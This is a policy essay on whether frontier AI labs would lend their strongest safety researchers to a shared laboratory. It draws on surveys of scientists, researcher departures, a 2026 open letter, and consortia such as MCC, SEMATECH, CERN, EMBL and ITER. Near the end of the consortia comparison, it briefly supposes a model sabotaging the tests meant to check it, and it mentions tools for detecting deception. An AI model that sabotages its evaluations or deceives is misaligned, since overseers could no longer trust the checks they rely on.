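Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in how much they allowed scientists to publish. Some wanted a lot of extra money to give up publishing, while others seemed to regard publishing as a burden. More able scientists asked for more money to give it up because they cared more about publishing. Sauermann and Roach's later study of over 1,900 doctoral candidates, *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*,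 again found that most preferred jobs that allowed publishing but that some would give it up for almost nothing.

The link with ability is encouraging for a shared body because it suggests that a promise of freedom to publish would appeal most to the researchers the body most wants to recruit. But the body could not easily keep that promise to Ruth if every member lab reviewed her papers first.

Ruth's reasons for wanting to publish also matter. Sauermann and Roach found that scientists' reasons helped predict how much money they would want in exchange for not publishing. A joint laboratory that passed her methods privately to three rivals would give Ruth much of what she wants if she mainly wants other labs to use them, but it would do little for her if she mainly wants a public reputation.

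People who work at frontier labs may care less about publishing than other scientists. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Those who preferred industry to academia cared less about independence and publishing, and more about salary and access to resources. AI researchers may well have sorted themselves the same way, though some safety researchers joined a lab because they thought they could prevent the most harm there.

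These preferences can change quickly. Roach and Sauermann later followed 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities, according to Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers*. At the start, 80 per cent were interested in an academic career, but a third of those had lost interest entirely by the time they neared graduation. A researcher who joined a lab in 2023 for its computers may want something else by now.

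All these studies looked at people early in their careers who were choosing an ordinary job. They are fairly good evidence that the freedom to publish is worth money to many scientists, but weak evidence about a senior researcher who can join a shared effort for two years and then return.

### Why safety researchers have left labs

Surveys of AI researchers have covered the dangers of AI more often than where researchers would like to work. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Someone who shares that fear might stay at a lab to make it more careful, or leave so that she can criticise it.

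Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, as the company disbanded the team he advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Obsolete Newsletter. He said he wanted to publish more freely, be more independent and work on problems that affect the whole industry. A researcher with those goals would be well suited to a shared safety effort.

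Others left because they had lost faith in their employers. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had left, and that people focused on it were "being increasingly marginalized". Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to PBS (2026).

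Not all of these people are likely recruits for a joint laboratory. Coxon complained about two of the companies that would probably fund and direct it. He might prefer an independent body that hired its own staff and could publish criticism of its funders.

Several of the best-known people who left OpenAI went straight to a rival. Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had become a lower priority than products. He joined Anthropic within weeks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He left Anthropic about six months later for Thinking Machines, an AI start-up. Brandom (2026) reports in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead at OpenAI,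 also went to Anthropic in January 2026.

Researchers don't always leave when their team is dissolved. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam stayed at OpenAI as "chief futurist" after the company dissolved the seven-person mission alignment team he led.

The moves to Anthropic suggest that researchers unhappy with safety at one lab may simply want a better lab. But those who moved had no joint laboratory with current models to choose instead, so their moves can't show that they would have turned one down. Anthropic also offered them valuable shares, and an outsider can't tell how much the shares mattered. These people aren't a fair sample either, because reporters write about famous researchers who resign, and researchers who stay rarely publish their reasons.

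The best figures on careers outside the labs come from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10 per cent founded their own safety organisations. So quite a few safety researchers will accept the risks of a new organisation. But most people join these programmes early in their careers, before they have a senior lab job to give up.

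### Should senior researchers leave the labs?

Geoffrey Irving, who moved from Google DeepMind to the UK's AI Security Institute, has argued more directly than most that others should leave the labs too. His original reason, given in *Why I joined AISI*, was that coordination over AI is important and gets too few resources. At the time, he still thought most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a lab, because labs had the newest models and could run experiments at full scale.

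He has since changed his mind. "This was a bad take!" he writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). He still thinks some research is easiest in a lab, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models, or full-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. But he says people at labs too easily come to believe this research matters most. He also says safety teams there pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies.

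In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that many safety researchers at labs are wrong to stay. Labs already employ a lot of them, so another one contributes less there than at a government institute or a non-profit. He thinks researchers overrate how irreplaceable they are, and that a lab would still do some of their work if they left. He doesn't want them all to leave, because a mass departure would probably do harm.

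This argument is convincing for a typical safety researcher but less so for the strongest ones. Ruth's lab, for example, could not easily replace her before a launch. Irving was also recruiting for the institute and starting his own non-profit when he gave this advice, though he had followed it himself.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, sees research management as a job in which a senior person might add a great deal. He told 80,000 Hours for *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that the field is badly short of research managers, who need some knowledge of safety research, management experience and skill with people. MATS Research found a similar shortage when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them.

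Suppose one senior researcher can supervise five juniors. A lab with 40 senior and 100 junior researchers could lose one senior researcher and still supervise every junior. A shared body with 3 senior researchers can take only 15 of its 30 good applicants, and a fourth senior researcher would let it take 5 more. This supports Irving's argument about where one more person adds most.

But a researcher who moved for this reason would spend much of her time supervising. If Ruth loves running experiments, she may not want the job in which she would be most useful. Nobody knows how common this is. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds anecdotes about the difficulty of recruiting leaders and founders, but no systematic data.

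The MATS interviews also contain a good argument for staying at a frontier lab. Frontier labs separate safety research from implementation, the work of building a safety method into a product without making the product worse at tasks such as coding or following instructions. MATS Research concludes that people cannot study this work outside the frontier labs. A brilliant implementation engineer would therefore have little to do at a joint laboratory without a product, however much she cared about safety.

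Even a researcher who wants only to reduce the risk from AI has to guess whether anyone would use her work. Say Ruth can make her own lab's models safer by 10 units if she stays, or build a tool at the joint laboratory that makes each lab that adopts it safer by 4 units. If all four labs adopt the tool, she achieves 16 units by going. If only two do, she achieves 8 and would have done more by staying. She can argue for a method in her own lab's launch meetings, but she may never meet the people who make launch decisions at a rival.

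A joint laboratory could improve those odds by having each member promise in advance to test every tool the laboratory produces and to explain in writing any decision not to use one. That promise would probably attract a researcher like Ruth more than a modest raise would.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, many employees of rival AI labs signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

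*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories in a copy of the list from 28 July, the day the letter appeared. Of these, 267 were anonymous and 70 left a public comment. Fortune later put the total at more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Several leading safety researchers also signed, including Jan Leike and Chris Olah of Anthropic and Anca Dragan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

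Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count by Andrew Trask on the first evening. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn. They cover all employees, so the percentages do not show what share of safety researchers signed.

The many researchers who signed the letter seem to want rival labs to cooperate, but their signatures don't show that they would staff a joint laboratory. They asked the government to develop tools and did not offer to develop them themselves. Signing did not put researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic at odds with their employers, since both companies endorsed the letter. It also took little time, and a researcher could sign and go back to working on the next launch.

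The signatories also disagreed among themselves, according to The Decoder. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", but a colleague who signed as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". Gao might gladly spend two years working out how to verify a slowdown, while a colleague who signed only to keep the option open might see no reason to leave a current project.

The list might still help a recruiter decide whom to approach. A joint laboratory could test this by offering jobs to a hundred safety researchers who signed and a hundred similar colleagues who didn't, then checking whether the signatories accepted more often.

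### A survey that would settle it

A better survey would use Sauermann and Roach's method and describe an actual job. It could ask safety researchers at every frontier lab:

> Your employer has agreed to lend you for two years to a laboratory that four rival labs share. Your pay and vesting would continue, your job would stay open, and you could study all four labs' current models. Would you go? If not, what is the smallest yearly payment that would change your mind?

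Survey respondents should get slightly different versions of the job offer. In some, the models would be a year old, the member labs could block papers, or three respected colleagues would already have agreed to join. Suppose 40 per cent accept the job with current models but only 15 per cent with old ones. Better model access would then probably help recruitment more than adding another million dollars to the budget.

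The survey would also have to identify the strongest researchers without relying on job titles. The employers MATS interviewed put most trust in the judgement of people who had worked directly with a candidate, so each respondent could name the five best safety researchers they have worked with. An outside organisation could then compare the answers of researchers named by several colleagues with the answers of everyone else. It could not share individual answers with the labs, because few people would tell their employer how readily they would leave.

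Some respondents who say they would take a hypothetical job would turn down a real one. The organisation could check this by offering the job, on the terms in the question, to a random tenth of those who said yes and giving them a month to accept.

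## Whom companies sent to earlier industry consortia

Nobody has yet asked AI safety researchers whether rival labs would lend their strongest people to a shared effort, but chip and computer companies have faced a similar choice. Between 1976 and the early 1990s, rival firms in the United States and Japan set up several shared laboratories and had to decide which engineers to lend. Companies kept their best people away from one of the two American laboratories and seem to have sent good ones to the other.

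### MCC and the researchers companies could spare

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) began work in 1983 and settled in Austin, Texas. William Norris, founder of the computer company Control Data, had persuaded other firms to pool research money because Japan planned to build a "fifth-generation" computer that would imitate human reasoning. Members paid a fee to join, then chose which projects to fund. According to Texas Monthly, the founders expected members to lend employees for several years, who would then bring their inventions back to their companies and explain them to colleagues.

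MCC's member companies wouldn't part with their best researchers. "There is always a tendency to send who's available, not who's best," Bobby Inman, MCC's first head, told Bivens (1985), in *People to Watch*. He said some firms had "undoubtedly" offered their best researchers money not to join.

Inman instead hired mostly from outside the member companies. By February 1985, outsiders made up about 60 per cent of MCC's 188 researchers and six of its seven project directors. The 20 members had therefore supplied about 75 researchers, an average of fewer than four each.

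Hiring outsiders also gave Inman some leverage over the member companies. Several reportedly worried that it would dilute their influence, and the share of staff from member companies rose over the following months. According to Bivens, most observers credited Inman with persuading companies to provide some of their more talented researchers after all. But the members never became MCC's main source of staff. They supplied about 35 per cent of its employees in September 1986 (Los Angeles Times, *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort*) and about 30 per cent of its researchers in 1988 (Cusumano 1989, *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*).

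Inman had an interest in blaming the members, since he had to justify hiring so many outsiders. He also raised his figure for outsiders, from 60 per cent of MCC's researchers in 1985 to 90 per cent when he later spoke to Texas Monthly. His original complaint is more credible because he made it while he still depended on the members for money and had good reason to flatter them. Cusumano, a management scholar at MIT, likewise wrote that members "did not always send their best researchers".

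IBM and AT&T, which had two of the strongest research organisations in the industry, did not join MCC. Bivens reports that they apparently expected to learn little from the other companies. If AI labs reason the same way, the leading lab will have the least reason to join a shared effort, and it may well employ many of the researchers the effort most needs.

### Results that the members didn't use

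Outside hiring gave MCC able researchers but left it with few people who knew the member companies from the inside. Some of the new researchers came from universities and didn't know how the industry worked. The companies also hesitated to describe their problems in detail in case competitors heard about them. MCC sent the members written reports, but Inman found that people weren't reading them.

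When a member company did send someone to review MCC's work, it often sent one of its own researchers. Laszlo Belady, who ran MCC's software research, told Texas Monthly that these researchers saw MCC as a competitor and wondered why their company didn't spend the money on them instead.

From 1985 to 1988, MCC used LISP in 70 per cent of its chip-design programs because LISP had looked like the language of the future, but none of the member companies adopted it. A few engineers on loan from those companies might have warned MCC early.

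Werner, who had worked on getting MCC's chip-design research to its members, writes in *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* that results often lay "fallow" at the companies and that many members felt they weren't even recovering their investment. By 1994, MCC's private funding had fallen to less than half its peak of more than $60 million a year.

Some of the neglected work was good. Katherine Hammer wrote software at MCC that moved data between databases, but none of the companies that had funded it wanted to sell it. She left in 1990 to run a company that did, and sales came to $3.5 million in the first full year.

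An AI safety body that hired outsiders could avoid part of this problem by publishing its results, which MCC's members didn't want to do because they considered the research proprietary. But each lab would still need someone to make a published method work on its own models, and the obvious person would be a researcher who had helped develop the method and then returned to the lab.

### Why companies sent better people to SEMATECH

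IBM and AT&T became members of SEMATECH, the chip-manufacturing consortium. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that the industry agreed for the first time to put "quality people" into a partnership with government. Members sent SEMATECH 181 assignees, an average of about 13 per member, which was more than three times MCC's average in early 1985.

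One reason was that SEMATECH's members were already losing to Japanese competitors. Moore says that American plants got 80 to 90 per cent of their wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) through production, while Japanese plants managed 98 per cent. With the same equipment, a Japanese plant produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time. Intel, like most of the industry, lost money in 1986. MCC's members, by contrast, had been worried about a computer that Japan might build in the 1990s.

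This probably made engineers easier to release. An engineer at SEMATECH would be working on a problem his own company urgently needed to solve, so the company gave up less by lending him.

SEMATECH's choice of subject also made it easier for members to cooperate. Its charter barred it from making chips for sale, and it worked on general manufacturing methods and left chip design to its members. In 1989 it shifted more of its effort to helping manufacturing equipment makers. An internal study had found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Every member could use better equipment without revealing its chip designs to the others. In the terms of the contribution model, a company lost only a small share of the value of the results because its rivals also had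 them.

IBM may have joined SEMATECH but not MCC because it could do without its rivals' research but still needed suppliers of good equipment. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989) reports that Sanford Kane, an IBM vice president, said the company supported SEMATECH because it preferred local suppliers and did not want to depend on Japanese competitors for chips and equipment.

Cooperation became harder when SEMATECH's work came closer to a member's own products. AT&T lent SEMATECH the process for making one of its memory chips, along with staff to help set it up. But AT&T considered the process proprietary, so SEMATECH couldn't share the details with other members. GAO reports that SEMATECH's chief operating officer saw no benefit to members in improving the process further.

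Federal money also helped. The government paid about half of SEMATECH's budget, so the average member got access to a $200 million programme for about $7 million a year. That gave companies a good reason to join, but they could still send mediocre engineers. The money may have affected staffing more by making SEMATECH look permanent. Its chief executive, Robert Noyce, told Mayer that the government's participation had given the industry confidence that the consortium would last. An engineer deciding whether to move to Texas for two years would have wanted the same assurance.

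Noyce's reputation helped SEMATECH attract engineers. He had co-invented the integrated circuit and founded Intel with Moore, and few people in the industry were more respected. But MCC also had a well-known chief executive, and companies kept sending people to SEMATECH after Noyce died in 1990. In 1992 assignees still made up about 60 per cent of its technical staff. Noyce probably mattered most in the early days, when engineers had little else to judge the consortium by.

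SEMATECH started slowly, with no full-time leader until Noyce arrived in July 1988 after a long search. Moore recalls that some members expected it to give them the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily on production lines and made little progress.

Early confusion about SEMATECH's programmes may have affected whom the companies sent. One senior assignee told GAO that his company got better at screening candidates once the programmes had a clearer focus and it knew more about the jobs. If a shared safety effort recruited before settling on its research, even labs that meant to send good people could have trouble choosing them.

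### How good SEMATECH's assignees were

Moore was not a neutral judge of the people the industry sent, since Intel sent some of them. SEMATECH's own officials also told Mayer that they had no trouble recruiting people who were "among the best" at their companies. Mayer, writing for the federal council that advised on SEMATECH, still doubted that able people on fast career tracks would generally want to spend two years away from "the politics and the opportunities" of their home companies.

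GAO looked for better evidence in the personnel files of 20 randomly chosen assignees. Sixteen files contained ratings by the SEMATECH managers who had interviewed the assignee. Ten of those 16 assignees had at least one "outstanding" rating, and the other six had at least one "acceptable" rating.

GAO's figure of ten out of sixteen is less impressive than it sounds because one enthusiastic interviewer was enough to put a candidate in the top group. If four managers interviewed each candidate, and each manager independently rated one candidate in five as outstanding, about 59 per cent of candidates would get at least one such rating, which is close to what GAO found. Some interviewers were also assignees and may have been reluctant to mark down people from their own companies.

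The files suggest that rapid hiring lowered the standard. SEMATECH's staff grew from 40 to 417 during 1988, and five of the six candidates without an outstanding rating joined late that year or in January 1989.

GAO reported that by 1992 the members' technical representatives on SEMATECH's advisory board rated the assignees' quality as "high" or "very high", although the representatives' own companies had chosen those assignees. GAO also interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who had gone home between June 1990 and May 1991. Almost all would have accepted the posting again, and 13 thought it had been valuable or very valuable for their careers. The sample did not include people who had turned down a posting because they feared for their careers.

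The studies of SEMATECH's economic effects also don't show whether companies kept their better engineers at home. In one, Link, Teece and Finan estimated the return that members earned on a sample of projects. According to Flamm and Wang, the study counted a benefit as zero when a company wouldn't guess its value. Even a precise estimate of the return wouldn't have answered the question. Researchers would have had to compare assignees' earlier performance ratings with those of similar colleagues who didn't go.

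SEMATECH's results were good but less than it had promised. It aimed to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992, but GAO expected the industry only to match Japan in equipment by then. American companies later regained much of their market share. Moore gave SEMATECH some of the credit but said many other things had contributed.

SEMATECH probably got good engineers. Its members lent many more people than MCC's members had, several companies carefully screened the people they sent, and I know of no SEMATECH executive who complained as Inman did.

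SEMATECH may not have got the very best engineers, but it hardly needed them. It asked for people in the top 10 to 15 per cent. A company with 200 suitable engineers would have had 20 to 30 at that level and could have lent 13 without losing them all. A frontier lab with 20 interpretability researchers would have two or three, including Ruth.

### Japan's joint chip laboratory

SEMATECH's founders had in mind a Japanese government-backed project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technique of putting huge numbers of components on one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part in the project from 1976 to 1980. It cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*.

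About 100 researchers from the five companies and the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory worked full-time at a joint laboratory in space rented from NEC. The director, Yasuo Tarui, came from the government laboratory. In *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, he attributes the joint laboratory's success partly to a focus on "fundamental and common problems", such as how to grow silicon crystals and make very small features on them. The laboratory did not do design work closely related to the companies' products. Tarui also thinks that working together every day gradually made the researchers loyal to one another, like people who had eaten "from the same rice cooker".

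It is unclear whether Tarui or the companies picked the individual researchers, so the project can't show whether a shared laboratory does better when its director chooses them. Tarui was also describing his own laboratory, though the companies' later behaviour offers a partial check on his account. The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) summarises a speaker's recollection that there was virtually no such collaboration in the industry during the 1980s. According to Fujimura's *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (2009), policymakers had been very pleased with the project and launched a series of similar ones when the industry slumped in the 1990s. The companies may have seen little need for another joint laboratory while they were doing well.

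### The Fifth Generation institute

The Japanese computer project that had alarmed MCC's founders also had difficulty with staffing. The government opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology in Tokyo in 1982, and eight companies agreed to send researchers. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted that everyone else be under 35. According to *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), he hand-picked most of the first 40 researchers for three-year stays.

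Fuchi could choose well because he had already seen many of the candidates at work on the committees that planned the institute. His age limit may also have made the loans easier. Japanese companies promoted people largely by seniority, so a researcher of 30 could take on responsibilities at the institute that his employer would not have given him for years. The employer also avoided losing a senior manager. But the rule excluded any outstanding researcher of 40.

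The companies were much less keen than the researchers. The government had wanted them to share the cost, but they declined, and it ended up paying for their researchers as well. According to Cusumano, they were reluctant mainly because the research was risky and had no obvious commercial use, and because most of it took place in the institute's own laboratories. In earlier government projects, companies had often done the work on their own premises and could use the money to support research they already wanted to do.

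Some companies sent people "only under duress" from the industry ministry, according to Feigenbaum and McCorduck. These recruits shared their employers' doubts about the project and disliked its lack of structure. Within two months they had caused enough trouble that a delegation of their colleagues asked Fuchi to do something about it. He hoped to win them over.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck admired Fuchi and wanted the United States to respond with its own programme, so they had reason to make his team sound formidable. The computer scientist John McCarthy was less impressed in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He had visited the institute, asked who was working on giving computers common sense, and learned that nobody was. He thought the problem probably didn't suit people on loan from computer companies for three years.

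The institute's later record partly supports both views. American experts who examined its work up to 1987 praised its "superb software engineering design work". But by 1989 its hardware was a year or two behind schedule, and few researchers outside the project seemed to use its machines. Young engineers on loan could evidently build difficult systems when they had a plan to follow. Some AI safety work is of that kind, such as building tools for testing models, but the field also has problems that nobody yet has a plan for.

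Another Japanese project may be closer to the frontier labs' situation. In 1985 a group of mostly smaller software firms began work on generating programs automatically from a description of what they should do. The largest computer companies did not take part directly, and Cusumano thinks this limited the skills available to the project. Most of them were already doing similar research and probably saw no benefit in joining. Every frontier lab also has its own safety researchers and might question what a shared programme would add.

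### What made the difference

| Laboratory | Who chose the researchers | Terms | Main evidence of their quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Members offered people; Inman turned many down and hired outsiders | Loans of several years planned, but most researchers were outside hires | Inman's complaints and the share of outsiders |
| SEMATECH | Members screened candidates; SEMATECH interviewed them | Usually two years, then back to the member | Ratings by SEMATECH managers and member companies |
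| VLSI laboratory | Unclear | Full-time work at a joint site | The director's recollections |
| Fifth Generation institute | Fuchi chose most of them, all under 35 | Three years | Visitors' impressions and an American expert review |

The members of all four laboratories competed with one another, so rivalry alone can't explain why some laboratories got better people than others. Rivalry did less harm at SEMATECH and the VLSI laboratory, which mostly avoided working on their members' products. A tool for detecting deception in any model is a little like better chip-making equipment, but safety research can't always stay separate from products, because some safety methods also make a model easier to sell.

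A strong leader seems to have won over researchers more than their employers. Fuchi had given up a secure government post to run the institute, and his recruits adored him, but their companies still wouldn't fund it. Inman was well known too, but he got the staff he wanted mainly by hiring people who didn't need a member company's permission.

The right to return made it easier for an engineer to accept a loan, but it didn't guarantee that he would go back to his company. By June 1989, 41 assignees had left SEMATECH. Nine had never intended to move to Texas, and eight had been there only temporarily. Of the other 24, twelve completed their assignments and went home, eight retired or resigned from their companies, three didn't fit in, and one went back early for another job at his company. GAO warned that it was too soon to judge the programme, and these early figures leave out most of the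 people who would complete their two years. But companies also lost researchers to other companies and universities after sending them to the Fifth Generation institute, which Tick (1992) thinks surprised some of the employers (*ICOT Evaluation Report*).

SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that the jobs assignees received when they returned to their companies would shape how their colleagues saw a posting to the consortium. If an AI lab kept its promise to give a researcher her old job back but promoted someone else while she was away, it would probably have trouble finding a second volunteer.

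The most important difference between MCC and SEMATECH was probably how soon the members expected to suffer if they did nothing. MCC's members feared the fifth-generation computer, a threat that was years away and turned out to be exaggerated, while SEMATECH's members were already losing money. Many people at the frontier labs believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but a manager with a launch in four months may treat that danger much as MCC's members treated the fifth-generation computer. She would have more reason to lend a strong researcher if the shared effort addressed a problem that was already delaying her own releases, such as how to show that a new model won't sabotage the tests meant to check it.

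## How CERN, EMBL and ITER recruit

A university gives up very little when its physicist joins an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because the experiment is the research it pays her to do. A company that lent an engineer to SEMATECH, by contrast, gave up two years of his work. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) hires scientists early in their careers and makes most of them leave within nine years. The fusion project ITER employs some of its staff and borrows others, and leaves much of the work to agencies it doesn't control.

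### Physicists who work at CERN for somebody else

CERN employs only a small share of the people who do research there. At the end of 2025 it had 2,575 full-time-equivalent staff, about a third of them on fixed-term contracts, and 1,235 fellows and graduates, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). It also had 12,639 "users", nearly five for every member of staff, who work on its experiments but belong to other institutes.

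The comparison slightly overstates the users' role, because it counts a professor who visits twice a year the same as an engineer who has lived near Geneva for a decade. Users can also be students or technicians rather than leading physicists. The four large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's biggest accelerator, had 3,283 doctoral students between them.

CERN's staff mostly build and run its machines. According to its *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007), as updated in 2016, fixed-term contracts let the laboratory adjust staff numbers as projects start and end, and bring in young people who know the latest technology. Permanent contracts keep specialists who are essential to projects lasting decades.

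A CERN user signs a contract of association. She names whoever employs or funds her on CERN's *Registration Form and Contract* (2024), and accepts that CERN will neither employ her nor cover her social insurance. She also states what share of her time she will spend at CERN. A professor could write 10 per cent and keep her chair, students and pension. Her institute may help pay for longer stays. Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics, reimburses some of its people's rent and pays for several private trips home, according to its guide *Living at CERN*.

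Users also run the experiments. For each large LHC experiment, a collaboration of universities and research institutes builds and operates the detector and analyses the data. CERN reserves a few posts, such as technical coordinator, for its own employees, but the spokesperson who leads an experiment is usually a user, according to the CERN Staff Association's *Getting to know the CERN Associated Members of Personnel (MPAs)*. A physicist can therefore lead a large LHC experiment without resigning from her university.

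An institute that joins a collaboration promises to contribute something specific, such as a component of the detector, a piece of software or people for night shifts. This discourages free-riding better than SEMATECH's head counts did. If an institute sends somebody incompetent to look after its component, the component fails and everyone knows which institute was responsible. ATLAS, one of the two largest experiments, also normally expects new members to do substantial technical work before their names go on its papers. AI labs could divide a set of shared testing tools among themselves in the same way. They would find it much harder to divide up a search for new ideas, because nobody notices when a researcher misses an idea that a better one would have had.

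Universities lend their best particle physicists freely mainly because those physicists would have no collisions to study at home. A university also shares the credit for its physicist's papers and loses nothing when physicists elsewhere read them. In the contribution model, the loss from sending her, c, and the loss from sharing the results, r, are both close to zero. Ruth's lab, by contrast, would give up the work she could do on its own models, and its rivals might make money from what she found.

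Rivalry itself does no harm at CERN. ATLAS and CMS, the other very large experiment, built different detectors to look for the same particles. They analysed their data separately and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day in 2012, and each result made the other more convincing. But the two teams were competing for credit, which scientists get by publishing. AI labs also compete for customers, and they may lose some if they publish their research.

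### EMBL's nine-year limit

EMBL had 1,990 full-time-equivalent personnel in 2025, including 1,256 staff members, 282 postdocs and 232 PhD students, according to its *People, Processes, Places*. Most of its scientific contracts last no more than nine years. Group leaders, who run small research teams, usually get five years and can get four more after an outside review.

EMBL typically appoints group leaders early in their careers, to their first independent position, according to an advertisement headed *Group Leader*. In another advertisement, it promises full scientific independence, core funding and access to its facilities. An early-career biologist might wait years for all of these at a university, so EMBL can attract her without offering an unusually high salary.

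The policy's most famous result came almost at once. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus came to EMBL in 1978, both in their thirties, and shared a small laboratory where they identified genes that shape the fruit fly embryo. Both had left by the early 1980s. Their work there won them a share of a Nobel Prize in 1995.

Most people who leave EMBL stay in public research. *Alumni Impact Report 2017* (Miller and Hadley, 2017) describes a survey that 1,232 former staff completed in 2015. Of the respondents who had been scientific staff, 76 per cent worked in academia and 16 per cent in industry. Only a third of those invited took part, though they resembled EMBL's alumni as a whole in nationality, former site and leaving date. A later study, *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*, covers 2,284 people. EMBL's *Academia, industry, or somewhere else?* reports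 that most of its former students and postdocs still go into academia, but a growing share do something else.

These figures don't separate out group leaders, whose careers are easier to follow by name. Matthias Mann, a group leader in the 1990s, went on to direct a Max Planck institute, and David Tollervey went on to direct a research centre in Edinburgh. Moritz Gerstung now heads a division for AI in oncology at the German Cancer Research Center. Tony Hyman left in 1999, helped found another Max Planck institute, and returned in 2026 as EMBL's director general. Kai Simons and Francis Stewart took their whole laboratories to Dresden. EMBL prefers to mention its successes, so these examples don't show what most former group leaders go on to do.

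Paul Nurse, then head of the Francis Crick Institute in London, told Miller and Hadley that his institute had adopted EMBL's approach of "training group leaders to the very highest standards and then exporting them elsewhere". The limit has exceptions. Peer Bork, one of EMBL's most cited scientists, worked there for more than thirty years.

EMBL has had less success attracting established scientists. A sabbatical scheme it launched in 2023 for professors and other senior researchers had supported 15 long visits by the time of its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That number probably depends on funding as well as demand. But unlike particle physicists, who have no alternative to the LHC, senior biologists can often find good equipment closer to home.

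A safety laboratory could copy EMBL's way of hiring more easily than CERN's, because a researcher finishing her doctorate has no unvested shares to lose and no manager who can refuse to release her. But she has never trained a frontier model, so she would lack some of the knowledge that makes Ruth valuable. The laboratory would be hiring her in the hope that she later becomes one of the strongest researchers, and the frontier labs could do the same and offer her more money.

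Nine-year contracts would be far too long for a shared AI safety effort. A researcher who began one in December 2017, six months after Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would only be leaving now. If she left after three years instead, she would probably join a frontier lab, where most of the well-paid jobs are. That might be useful, because a steady flow of former staff would bring the effort's methods into the labs. MCC's member companies left its results unused partly because few of their employees had worked on them.

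### ITER's divided authority

ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The central ITER Organization employs roughly a thousand people directly, usually on contracts of up to five years. It also borrows project associates from institutes in the member countries, which continue to employ them. Each member also has a domestic agency with its own staff and budget, which orders parts from companies at home and delivers them to France.

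ITER's members chose to contribute mostly parts because each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. Europe and South Korea, for example, make different sections of the same steel vacuum vessel. The director-general had to make everything fit together, but he couldn't give orders to the members' agencies or spend their money.

ITER's founding agreement requires an outside assessment of its management every two years. William Madia, a former director of the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the 2013 assessment, which was severe. He and his colleagues urged the members to replace the director-general sooner than planned, cut the number of senior managers and simplify the bureaucracy. They also wanted to align the interests of the central organisation and the agencies, since an agency could protect its own budget at the expense of the project.

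Better recruitment alone would not have solved this. An excellent engineer in France who found a flaw in a component might still have had to persuade an agency on another continent to pay for a new design. The members had also divided the first senior posts among themselves, so nationality mattered as well as ability.

CERN is under similar pressure from its funders. Germany pays about 20 per cent of CERN's budget but supplies 6 per cent of its staff, according to Evrard (2025), in *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN*. Evrard quotes CERN's director-general as saying that several underrepresented countries have openly said their support for its next accelerator might depend on getting more of the jobs. CERN now tries to include people from underrepresented countries among the finalists for each post, and invites no more than half of the candidates from overrepresented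 ones. Verth (2026), in *Report by the Chair of TREF, Sarah Verth, to the Finance Committee*, sees early signs that this is working. AI labs that jointly paid for a safety body would probably want their share of its posts too. CERN's users are largely unaffected by this pressure, because their own institutes choose and pay them.

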